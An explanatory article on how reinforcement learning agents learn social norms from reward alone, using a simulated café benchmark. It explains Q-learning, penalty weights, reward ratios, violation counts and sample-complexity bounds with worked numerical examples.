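# How quickly reinforcement learning agents learn social norms from scratch

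## What it means to learn a norm from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards and penalties, without being shown the right action. A social norm is a community's shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not permitted, upheld by reactions to violations. An agent that enters a community without knowing its norms can learn them only from its rewards and penalties and from the behaviour of others. Researchers have asked how much experience such an agent needs before it behaves acceptably, and how much harm its mistakes do in the meantime. They have mostly used proofs and simulations, and occasionally experiments in which people give the rewards.

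*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for newcomers facing an unknown norm, illustrates the problem in a small simulated café. A learning agent shares a grid with other customers. Its errand is to reach the counter and then leave by a given door. Under one possible norm, the queue starts one cell to the left of the counter and runs straight back. No wall protects the queue, so the agent can walk directly to the counter, and the simulation moves anyone standing there to a neighbouring cell. A red X then marks the agent for one time step, and it loses 20 points, compared with the 10 it earns for completing that leg of the errand. The X comes with no explanation, so the agent has to infer something like "join at the back" from the lost points.

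### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state (here, roughly, where everyone is and which leg of the errand comes next), picks an action from a fixed set (up, down, left, right or wait) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. The policy should maximise the return, the total reward over an episode. This total is usually discounted, so a reward that arrives *s* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*s*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

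Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule by which one step of experience changes the table:

Q_new(x, a) = (1 − α) · Q_old(x, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q_old(y, b)]

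Here r is the reward the agent just received and y is the state it reached. The maximum is over all actions b available in y, so it is the table's current estimate of the best return from y. The learning factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the entry.

This example uses the café's reward values but ends the episode at the counter for simplicity. α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and every entry starts at 0. The newcomer pushes a customer off the counter cell. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for the step, 5 for the collision and 20 for the violation, so r is −15.1. The entry for that push becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−15.1) = −1.51, which is already lower than the 0 for any action the newcomer has not yet tried in that state. A second push lowers the entry to −2.87.

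Learning what to do instead takes longer. Suppose the newcomer joins the queue properly and steps from the front of it to the counter. That step earns 9.9, and its entry rises to 0.99. The move before it, from second place to the front, earned only the step cost, so its entry is −0.01. That entry doesn't reflect the later reward until the next trip, when the maximum in the formula picks up the 0.99 and raises the entry to about 0.08. The reward's influence moves back one place per trip, so it reaches the back of a six-place queue on the sixth trip at the earliest. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or penalty.

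An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry may never discover the queue, so it must explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the true values with probability 1, under conditions on the learning factor and provided that the agent tries every action in every state without limit. Those actions include the forbidden ones, so an agent that meets this condition never entirely stops violating the norm.

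The usual compromise is to act at random with some probability ε and greedily otherwise. Li and colleagues trained their café agents this way for a million steps per norm, lowering ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 300,000 steps and holding it there. That is roughly 190,000 random choices per norm, made in a room full of other customers.

### What makes a rule a norm

Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. A sanction is any reaction to a violation that leaves the violator worse off. The definition draws on Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's 2012 theory of social order, which Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell summarise in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In this theory, people can punish violations that did not harm them. Bystanders mock, criticise or exclude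 somebody because the whole group classifies the act as impermissible, whereas a customer who shoves back out of private annoyance is only retaliating.

The definition in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) also requires that enough members of the community actually follow the rule, and it lets the demand vary in strength from "suggested" to "required". *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. This definition comes closest to describing what an agent learns from reward alone, because sanctions are the only part of a norm that affects the agent's reward.

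The definition separates norms from physical constraints and task goals, which a newcomer could easily confuse with them. A wall stops an agent that walks into it, but an agent that jumps the queue still reaches the counter, so the newcomer cannot learn what the community permits by seeing which moves succeed. The task goal doesn't require following the norm either. In the café, the newcomer can complete its errand without following it, and Li and colleagues arranged their tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

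A norm also differs, more subtly, from a convention that merely coordinates behavior. Two people who meet in a corridor do well to pass on the same side. If they guess differently, they bump into each other, but that is the only consequence, and no bystander objects. Malle and colleagues draw a similar line between norms and widespread preferences: many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of each other, whereas they do demand that others get in line. In some communities in the café study, the norm forbids moving on two consecutive turns, and an agent that does so receives a sanction. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had all the background agents move one turn and wait the next while the real norm concerned something else, such as which door to use. Alternating between moving and waiting is a norm only in the first case, although the visible pattern is the same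 in both.

### The norm as a term in the reward

The newcomer's reward in the café is the task reward minus a penalty for each sanctioned act:

R = R_task − λ · ω

ω is 1 on a step where the newcomer receives a sanction and 0 otherwise, and the penalty weight λ is 20. One violation therefore cancels the reward for both legs of the errand, and Li and colleagues conclude that a reward-maximising agent never gains by choosing a path that violates a norm over a compliant path to the same goals.

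That is right for an agent that has already found the compliant path, but the incentives are different before then. In a 100-step episode, ignoring discounting and collisions, finishing the errand within the norm in 30 steps returns 20 − 3 = 17. Finishing in 20 steps returns −2 with one violation and −22 with two, while standing still throughout returns −10. So an agent that has not yet discovered the queue does better to jump it once than to do nothing, but if its direct route involves two violations, it does better to do nothing. If the penalty is much lighter, breaking the norm can return more than following it. With λ at 1, a 20-step trip with one violation returns 17 and a compliant 50-step trip returns 15.

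There is no obvious principle for choosing λ. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes the same difficulty in an earlier framework, normative restraining bolts, which enforces norms by penalizing violations. Users have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms change.

Combining the norm with other penalties in a single number also loses information. The −15.1 from the push mixes a collision penalty, which applies in every community, with a norm penalty that applies only in this one. Malle and colleagues object that a plain reward function cannot distinguish a community's norms from other people's personal preferences. An agent may learn to avoid the right moves in the right places without any internal representation of the rule. Whether that counts as learning the norm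 depends on where the agent will have to apply it. What it has learned will be enough for the same café next week, but perhaps not for a post office with the same queueing rule.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) explicitly represents a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Its agents subtract an expected cost of violation, weighted by how probable they currently consider each candidate norm. This cost is internal to the agent, so it can motivate compliance before anyone has punished the agent.

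### How empty an empty start is

"No prior knowledge" covers several quite different starting points. An agent learning from scratch has the least to build on. It starts with a table of arbitrary values or a neural network with random weights, and has no demonstrations, stated norms or pretraining. Oldenburg and Tan's learner begins with a low belief in every candidate norm, but it already has a formal language for expressing the candidates, a reasonably accurate model of how its world works, and the assumption that everyone else follows some shared set of norms. A pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge, including a great deal about cafés and queues, and lacks only the local rule. Li and colleagues made their norms deliberately arbitrary (some of the literature calls such norms "silly rules") so that recalling familiar customs would not be enough. Malle and colleagues would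 start a robot at the other extreme, with a base of norms collected from members of the community, and then refine those norms through feedback.

Even an agent that learns from scratch starts with built-in assumptions. Watkins and Dayan's rule takes the initial table of action values as given, and those values affect which actions the agent tries. If every entry starts at 0, a punished action immediately ranks below an untried one, so the agent tries something new. If every entry starts far below any real penalty, the agent keeps repeating whatever it tried first.

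The café agents trained from scratch are deep Q-networks, which use a neural network instead of the table because there are too many states to list. The convergence proof assumes a table, and Watkins had already shown that convergence can fail with other representations. Each network receives 553 to 585 numbers per step, including a map of the room, the other agents' positions, the shortest-path distance to the current goal, the moves the walls allow, and the violation markers on the newcomer and everyone else. Li and colleagues withheld the norm and the other agents' goals.

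The choice of inputs limits which norms the agent can learn. One norm in the collection permits an agent to sit down only if it has already visited a marked zone. None of the listed inputs records such a visit, and the networks have no memory. Sitting down can therefore bring a penalty in one situation but not in another that looks identical to the agent, and no amount of training on those inputs alone would teach it to tell the two apart reliably.

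The designer also supplies the reward function, which may be the greatest help an agent gets in learning norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions in response. A programmer who converts each red X into −20 detects the sanction for the agent. In a real café, the sanction might be a cough or a remark to somebody else, and the agent would have to recognise it as a sanction before learning from it.

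### Why norms are hard targets

A sanction marks one act in one situation as forbidden but leaves open which feature of the act was at fault: the cell, the turn, the direction or the people nearby. Compliance usually brings no signal. As the agent improves, it commits fewer violations and so gets less evidence from them. Learning is harder outside simulations, because communities rarely state their norms and, as Malle and colleagues note, the feedback that a learner observes is limited and often opaque. Often the only way to learn what a group considers wrong is to watch what its members avoid and what they punish.

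Delay makes credit assignment harder. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) uses a foraging game in which some berries are poisonous but harm the eater only later. By then the agent has done many other things, so it is hard to learn from reward alone that the berry caused the harm. When the community treats that berry as taboo and other agents punish whoever eats it, the penalty provides an earlier signal, and the agents benefit. So a norm can be easier to learn than the fact about the world behind it, as long as the sanction closely follows the act. A late sanction, such as exclusion from a group days after the offence, would lose that advantage.

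In the foraging game, the agents who punish are still learning to punish, which violates an assumption of Watkins and Dayan's proof. The proof requires that the average reward for an action depend only on the state and the action, but here it also depends on how much the other agents have learned. If only one violation in four draws a sanction of 20 points, the average penalty is 5, and jumping the queue for 10 points gains 5 on average. Once enforcement becomes reliable, the same act loses points, and the agent's earlier estimates are wrong. Agents that learn separately cannot look up each other's rewards or policies to correct those estimates, and Vinitsky and colleagues point out that sanctions may then be the only public signal. Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the café by scripting every agent except the newcomer, fixing the norm, and making each sanction public and immediate.

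## How the speed of norm learning is measured

How quickly an agent learns a norm depends on what counts as having learned it. By standing still, a newcomer to the café can stop losing points to sanctions long before it can complete its errand without a violation. Researchers measure the agent's return, the number of samples it used, the violations it committed while learning and, in populations, the share of agents that follow the norm. The same two agents can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure used.

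### Three uses of "learning phase"

Many studies report their results by learning phase, which can mean a period with feedback before a test, a block of training (early, middle or late), or a stage in which agents acquire a skill that later skills depend on.

When the phrase refers to a period with feedback, the experimenter fixes its length and then tests the agent with learning switched off. Li and colleagues give a language model 200 steps in the café, after which its stated belief about the norm stays fixed while it acts in new episodes. Their deep Q-networks also stop learning before the test. Testing this way measures what the agent has retained, but not how the agent treated the other customers while it was learning. To find out whether the agent needed all its learning steps, the experimenter has to test it at intervals, as Li and colleagues did with their networks at five points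 between 100,000 and a million steps.

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, divide learning into two phases. In the "normative constraint learning phase", an agent in a simulated supermarket learns from demonstrations which actions are permitted or obligatory. In the "task learning phase", it uses Q-learning to choose among the permitted actions. An episode count for the task phase alone omits the experience that went into the demonstrations, so it can't be compared directly with the count for an agent that learned from scratch.

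Early, middle and late blocks of training are parts of a learning curve. Köster and colleagues report that an arbitrary taboo improved outcomes in "the middle stages of learning". Such blocks are hard to compare across studies because their boundaries depend on how long the experimenter kept training. If researchers divide each run into thirds, step 400,000 falls in the middle third of a million-step run but in the first third of a three-million-step run.

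Stages of skill have no fixed boundaries. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), a later account of the berry-foraging game, populations first learn to stop punishing members who have not broken a taboo, because such punishment harms both sides. Agents must also learn to punish violators before anyone has a reason to avoid the forbidden berries. The researchers identified this sequence by probing what individual agents had learned. An agent may be slow to comply only because its neighbours are slow to enforce the taboo, so the time it takes to learn depends partly on them.

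### The reward ratio

Returns from different simulations have different scales, so researchers usually compare an agent's return with that of a reference agent. If G stands for return, the raw form of this comparison is

raw ratio = G_agent / G_reference

and the scaled form uses two references, a low one and a high one:

scaled ratio = (G_agent − G_low) / (G_high − G_low)

The scaled form gives 0 to an agent that matches the low reference and 1 to an agent that matches the high one. The low reference is often an agent that acts at random.

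"Reward ratio" has no agreed definition. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "rewards ratio" for the number of negative rewards divided by the number of positive ones, so a smaller value is better. Other works make the scaled comparison under different names. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, has an "Oracle-Normalized Score", where the high value comes from a programmed reference policy. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a "Human-Normalized Score", where the high value is a person's score at a video game.

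The café's reward values (10 per goal, −0.1 per step, −20 per violation) can be used to illustrate each form. Again ignoring discounting and collisions, a compliant 40-step route returns 16, a 30-step route with one violation returns −3, and waiting for 100 steps returns −10. The table uses the compliant agent as the reference for the raw ratio. For the scaled ratio, it uses the compliant agent as the high reference and the waiting agent as the low reference.

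| Behaviour | Return | Raw ratio | Scaled ratio | Return if the penalty is 5 | Scaled ratio if the penalty is 5 | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, 40 steps | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| One violation, 30 steps | −3 | −0.19 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Waiting, 100 steps | −10 | −0.63 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The violator completes the whole errand faster than the compliant agent and breaks the norm once. Its score of 0.27 doesn't mean it is about a quarter of the way to compliance, since the same behavior scores 0.85 with the lighter penalty. Its joint success, which requires achieving both goals without any violations, is zero under either penalty.

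The raw ratio is unreliable when returns can be negative, and norm penalties often make them so. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) reports reference returns of −79.14 for a random policy and −28.46 for an expert on a task called Spread. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.78, which makes random behaviour look almost three times as good as the expert's. The paper uses the scaled form, multiplied by 100, so the random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. Studies that divide one return by another sometimes rule the problem out by assumption. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) defines its "optimality ratio" for the case where no reward is negative, a condition that a newcomer who loses 20 points per violation will rarely satisfy. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative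 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that every denominator is positive.

A reference score close to zero also distorts the ratio. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a paper on a platform for testing agents on Atari games, gives examples of scores divided by a random agent's score. In Freeway, the random agent scores almost nothing, so learning agents that score 10 to 20 have normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent has a normalised score above 1. The raw ratio also changes if the designer adds a constant to every return, even though this doesn't affect the agents' relative performance. In the scaled form, the constant cancels out.

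The scaled form still depends on the choice of references. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the best return that any algorithm in the study achieved as the high reference, so adding a stronger algorithm would lower the others' scores. An agent can also score above 1 if it beats the high reference. For norms, the most informative high reference is probably an agent that knows the norm and completes the task. If the high reference is whichever agent had the highest return, and the penalty is light, that agent may be violating the norm.

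### The penalty weight

The reward ratio measures performance, whereas the designer chooses the penalty weight λ before training. The two are easy to confuse because λ affects the return, and therefore the ratio. In the worked example, changing λ changes the violator's score without any change in how well it has learned the norm. The violator's return is 17 − λ, so its scaled ratio is (27 − λ)/26. At a penalty of 27 it scores 0, the same as the agent that only waits. At a penalty of 1 it scores 1, the same as the compliant agent, and at lower penalties it outscores that agent.

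The size of a penalty means little unless it is compared with the task reward. In one of Scheutz and Little's supermarket tasks, an agent loses 50 points for a violation and 1 for each step, and gains 1,000 for reaching the shopping baskets. The violation penalty is a twentieth of that reward, whereas in the café a penalty of only 20 cancels the reward for a whole errand. Without discounting, an agent in the supermarket scores higher by taking a forbidden shortcut whenever it saves more than 50 steps.

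The penalty weight also affects how long learning takes. *ROSARL* (2023), which presents a method for learning safe behaviour from rewards alone, notes that too large a penalty can slow learning. A result at a single penalty weight therefore depends on both the learner and the designer's choice of weight. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly runs the same learner with penalties of 1 and 1,000 and treats the two as separate baselines.

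When agents have different reward functions, it makes more sense to compare their behaviour than their returns. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trains one agent on the task alone and another with an added term for social welfare, then compares them on measures such as collision probability. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps violations out of the reward altogether. Its agent learns separate estimates of the reward and violations to expect from each action. It first narrows its options by expected violations, then considers reward among the actions that remain. This removes the need to choose λ, and an observer can read each estimate on its own.

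### Formulas for samples, reward and violations

The simplest measure of speed is the number of samples an agent needs to reach a threshold. If m_k is its performance at a test after t_k steps, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the time to threshold τ as

T_τ = min { t_k : m_k > τ }

When speed is measured as the time an agent takes to pass a threshold, an agent that never passes it has an infinite time. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. It argues for fixing the score and counting samples, because needing twice as many samples for the same score clearly means half the efficiency, while doubling the score with the same number of samples has no such clear meaning.

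A threshold uses only one point on the learning curve. The area under the curve uses all of them. The textbook computes it by joining neighbouring tests with straight lines:

AUC = Σ_k ½ (m_k + m_{k+1}) (t_{k+1} − t_k)

If the tests are equally spaced, the average score gives nearly the same information as the area. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses this average of normalised returns and notes its connection to cumulative regret. The area can also be used to measure how much an agent gains from help. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) takes the area for an agent that a teacher led through easier tasks first and subtracts the area for an agent trained directly on the final task. In one environment, the difference was negative for the first 400 teacher steps, so help can look harmful if the researcher stops measuring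 early.

Regret is the reward an agent has missed by not behaving as well as possible from the start. If G* is the return of the best policy and G_k is the return in episode k, the cumulative regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_k (G* − G_k)

Regret here is measured against the policy with the highest return. If the penalty for breaking a norm is very light, that policy may break the norm, and a compliant agent can then accumulate regret in every episode. The best compliant policy is therefore a safer reference for measuring norm learning. Some works use "regret" to mean only the current policy's shortfall, without adding up past losses. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a mathematical model of learning from what humans reward, in which this expected shortfall eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of generations.

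Cumulative violations are a plain count, which uses the same ω as the café's reward formula:

V(T) = Σ_t ω_t

where the sum covers every step of training. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) reports this kind of total as "cost regret", alongside a "cost return" that measures violations per episode. A low cost return at the end of training is compatible with a very bad record along the way. Averages per episode have a further weakness, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out: where unsafe behaviour can end an episode early, an agent may learn to end episodes quickly and so keep its cost per episode low. That work proposes a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. It would separate an agent that spends 30 steps in a forbidden zone from one that steps into it once in each of 30 episodes, although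 both have 30 violations.

Some benchmarks divide violations by an allowed limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports reward in the scaled form but divides the agent's cost by a limit κ. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the same protocol and counts a policy as safe if its average cost stays within the limit, which is 10 per episode for one group of tasks and 5 for the others. A nonzero limit may suit a robot that can tolerate a few bumps, but a norm usually has a limit of zero. The 2023 benchmark adds a small constant ε to both cost and limit so that the division still works, but the result depends heavily on ε. With a limit of zero, a single violation gives a normalised cost of 11 if ε is 0.1 and 2 if ε is 1.

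*GUARD* (2023), another safety benchmark, divides each algorithm's cost by that of a standard algorithm, TRPO, on the same task. TRPO's cost rises considerably when moving "ghosts" replace fixed hazards, so the same normalised cost can mean many more violations in the harder task.

Joint success avoids weighing reward against violations. For one test episode,

J = 1 if the agent completes every goal and Σ_t ω_t = 0; otherwise J = 0

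and the reported figure is the average over episodes. Neither a quick violator nor an agent that waits out the episode can score on it. The price is that J treats one violation the same as fifty, and a near miss the same as standing still, so it can stay at zero while an agent improves a great deal. Reporting task completion and the number of violations next to it shows which part is missing.

In a population, the usual measure is the share of the N agents that follow the norm:

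A(t) = (number of agents following the norm at time t) / N

Researchers then report the time at which A(t) passes a chosen level. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) set this level at 90%, so all four agents in each population must adopt the behaviour. A(t) does not measure whether the norm is beneficial, so Oldenburg and Tan also measure the agents' total reward and the proportion of apple fields that dry out.

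### Two agents with the same final return

An invented pair of learning curves shows how much these measures can differ. Two newcomers each train in the café for 1,000 episodes with the usual reward values. A bold agent spends the first 200 episodes taking a 30-step route with two violations, for a return of −23. For the next 200 it commits one violation, for a return of −3. It then takes the compliant 40-step route, for a return of 16. A cautious agent spends its first 600 episodes waiting for the full 100 steps and also commits a violation in one episode out of ten, for an average return of −12. It then takes the compliant route too.

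| Measure | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final return per episode | 16 | 16 |
| Final joint success | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes before compliance | 400 | 600 |
| Steps before compliance | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Average return over training | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Cumulative regret | 11,600 | 16,800 |
| Cumulative violations | 600 | 60 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 16.7 | 0.8 |

The bold and cautious agents would score the same on a frozen test at the end. The bold agent learned from fewer samples and had lower regret, but it committed ten times as many violations against the other customers. The gap is even wider per step, at about 21 to 1, because the cautious agent's waiting adds harmless steps to the denominator.

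The ranking by regret depends on the penalty weight, and so on how much the designer decides a violation matters. If each violation carried a 30-point penalty and both agents behaved as before, the bold agent's regret would be 17,600 and the cautious agent's 17,400. In practice, a heavier penalty would also change how the agents learn.

Small decisions in processing the curves have similar effects. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* replaces negative normalised scores with zero before averaging, to reduce noise from the start of training. With waiting as the low reference, the bold agent scores −0.5 in each of its first 200 episodes and averages 0.55 over training. Replacing the negative scores with zero raises the average to 0.65, because the episodes with the most violations then count as no worse than waiting. This is a reasonable way to ignore a bad start on an ordinary task, but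 the bad start is much of what researchers want to measure when they study norm learning.

### Seeds, thresholds and units

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It can determine an agent's initial network weights, its exploratory moves and the people it meets. One agent may first join the back of the queue by chance in its tenth episode and another in its thousandth, so if two algorithms are run only once each, the difference between them may just be luck. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* averages three training runs, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* runs every method on the same 30 seeds, which are called matched seeds.

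Measuring how much luck in training affects an agent's performance requires training it several times with different seeds. *Agentick* tests each agent on 25 fixed seeds per task and difficulty level, for a total of 3,700 test episodes. This gives a good estimate of how well a particular agent performs, but not of whether training it again would produce an equally good one. In the café study, each type of network was trained once per norm for each version of the reward, so the spread in the learning curves shows how norms differ, but the effect of luck in training remains unknown.

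The way researchers combine runs can hide failures. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with a 95% confidence interval. This keeps a few outlier runs from distorting a comparison. But suppose 16 of 20 newcomers learn a norm perfectly and four never learn it. The interquartile mean drops the five worst and five best results, so it comes out as perfect compliance. The ordinary mean is 0.8, which reflects the four failures that matter to anyone who has to share a space with the agents.

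Averaged curves can also make sudden learning look gradual. If ten agents each jump from no compliance to full compliance, one after 100 episodes, the next after 200 and so on, the average rises steadily over 1,000 episodes.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows two learning curves that cross. One algorithm reaches the lower threshold first but never seems to reach the higher one, which the other does reach. In the café example, with a threshold of 0.25 on the scaled return, the bold agent would count as having learned after 200 episodes, though it still breaks the norm every time. With a threshold of fewer than 0.2 violations per episode, the cautious agent would meet the criterion from the start, when it has learned only to wait. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends including both requirements in the threshold, for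 example a service level above 0.85 and a violation rate below 0.01.

Setting the threshold relative to each agent's own best performance is riskier. *Maximum Entropy Hindsight Experience Replay* (2024) measures the time an agent takes to reach 95% of its own highest success rate, and acknowledges that agents which never learn then appear to learn quickly, because their best is so poor that they start close to it. Even a fixed threshold can mislead if performance falls back after crossing it, as it did in one environment in the teacher-student study. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold for several tests in a row is a sensible precaution.

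Finally, the measured speed depends on what counts as a sample. In the table above, the cautious agent needs 1.5 times as many episodes as the bold one but five times as many steps, because its early episodes last longer. The difference is more extreme in *Alignment by Socialization*, where the learned policy overtakes a fixed one after about 1,260 generations, or about nine exposures to each situation. Either number would be a fair measure of how much experience the policy needed. In simulations with several learners, a study must also choose whether to count the simulation's steps or add up the steps of each agent. If four agents all learn during a simulation of five million steps, they have 20 million steps of experience between them.

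Steps also differ in duration. In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021), a simulated robot moves among pedestrians in steps of 0.04 seconds, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 40 seconds. A million such steps would be about 11 hours of walking. If a step in the café took one second, a million steps would be more than 11 days of continuous errands. Baghi and Dudek also report computing time, which is a separate quantity. Changes to an earlier algorithm cut its training from 72 hours to about 28. Faster hardware can also shorten training, but it doesn't reduce the number of encounters with pedestrians.

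## What mathematical results say about the number of samples needed

An agent needs some minimum amount of experience, whatever algorithm it uses. Mathematicians prove lower bounds on this amount by constructing a set of possible worlds and showing that no algorithm can learn to behave well in all of them from fewer than a certain number of samples. They prove upper bounds by showing that a particular algorithm never needs more than a certain number. Most of these results concern reinforcement learning in general, so applying them to norms takes some interpretation.

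### The bound for a table of states and actions

The standard lower bound applies to a world with S states and A actions in each state. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is at least

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent: 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. ε is the permitted shortfall. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned policy's discounted return must come within ε of the best possible return from every state. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

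Azar and Munos (2012) proved this bound for estimating the values of actions, along with an upper bound of the same order, in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. A generative model is a simulator that lets the learner pick any state and action and see a sample of what happens next. A café newcomer with such a simulator could place itself and everyone else anywhere in the room. A real newcomer has to reach each situation through its own actions, which can only make learning harder.

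Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the powers of 1 − γ and ε with a world of two states. In one state, the agent earns a point per step and has a small chance each step of falling into the other, where it earns nothing and stays forever. For a norm learner, these could be good standing in a community and permanent exclusion. With γ at 0.99, a 0.337% chance of exclusion per step gives an expected return of 75, and a 0.300% chance gives about 77. To estimate the return to within one point, the learner has to tell these two worlds apart. But 3,000 samples would contain about ten exclusions in one world and nine in the other. With that much data, any estimation method has a more than 10% chance of being off by more than a point in at least one of the worlds.

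The factor SA appears because a sample from one state may provide no information about another. In the full proof, one action in one state may be slightly better than the default, so the learner has to test every state-action pair where this could be the case. An agent that stores its action values in a table has much the same problem, since a penalty for pushing in at the counter doesn't change the entry for pushing in at the door.

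The number of states also grows quickly. On a grid of 100 cells, a lone newcomer can be in 100 positions. Adding one other customer gives 9,900 arrangements, and adding a second gives 970,200. If the norm depends on whether the newcomer has already visited a marked zone, the state must also record that, which doubles the number of states.

The formula describes how the requirement grows, but it is a poor estimate of the actual number. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, it gives 5 billion. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves a version with an explicit constant, for a learner that must succeed with probability at least 3/4:

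(S − 2)A / (12,288 (1 − γ)³ ε²)

For the same values, this guarantees only that the learner needs at least about 406,000 samples in the worst case. The true worst-case requirement could be much higher, and a particular community could be much easier to learn.

Recent refinements mostly concern the upper bound. Azar and Munos's algorithm estimates how the world works and then plans, but their proof that it is optimal applies only when the number of samples is very large, of order S²A/(1 − γ)² or more. According to Chen and colleagues, work since 2020 has removed this condition, so the upper and lower bounds now match, up to logarithmic factors, at every useful level of accuracy. The number of samples that plain Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is worse by a factor of about 100 when γ is 0.99. One common explanation is that the maximum in its update rule tends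 to select actions whose values the agent has overestimated.

Applying the bound to norms is complicated because Chen and colleagues mostly assume that the learner already knows the reward function and needs samples only to learn how the world changes. A newcomer mainly needs to learn the rewards. If every violation brings an immediate sanction, the newcomer can learn the whole norm by trying each action once in each state. That takes SA samples, or 5,000 in the example, and requires committing every possible violation once.

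A near-optimal policy can also break the norm. In the earlier café example, a compliant trip returned 19 points more than a trip with one violation. An agent that jumps the queue on one trip in 19 therefore loses an average of one point per trip, so it would count as near-optimal if ε were one point.

### Choosing among candidate norms

An agent that starts with a list of candidate norms has much less to learn. Suppose there are 50 candidates, one of which is true, and each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates. The list shrinks from 50 to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so six observations are enough. In general, the number needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, rounded up, so a million candidates would take 20 observations.

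Some observations are less informative. If each of the 50 norms forbids a different cell of the floor, stepping onto a permitted cell rules out only one norm, so the search can take 49 steps.

A standard result in learning theory covers a learner that cannot choose its observations. It receives random examples of behaviour, each correctly labelled as permitted or forbidden, and keeps any norm that agrees with all of them. With N candidates, the number of examples that suffices is

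(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of situations in which a norm may be wrong, and δ is the acceptable probability of learning a norm that is wrong more often than that. A norm that is wrong in more than a share ε of situations agrees with *m* independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). The probability that any such norm among the *N* candidates agrees with all *m* examples is therefore at most *N*·e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 50 candidates require 139 examples and a million candidates require 337.

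The formula also shows how much the list reduces the number of examples needed. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, a norm could permit or forbid each of 5,000 state-action combinations, so there are 2^5000 possible norms. An agent that considers all of them needs about 69,400 examples. This number is again roughly proportional to SA, because the logarithm of the number of possible norms is proportional to SA.

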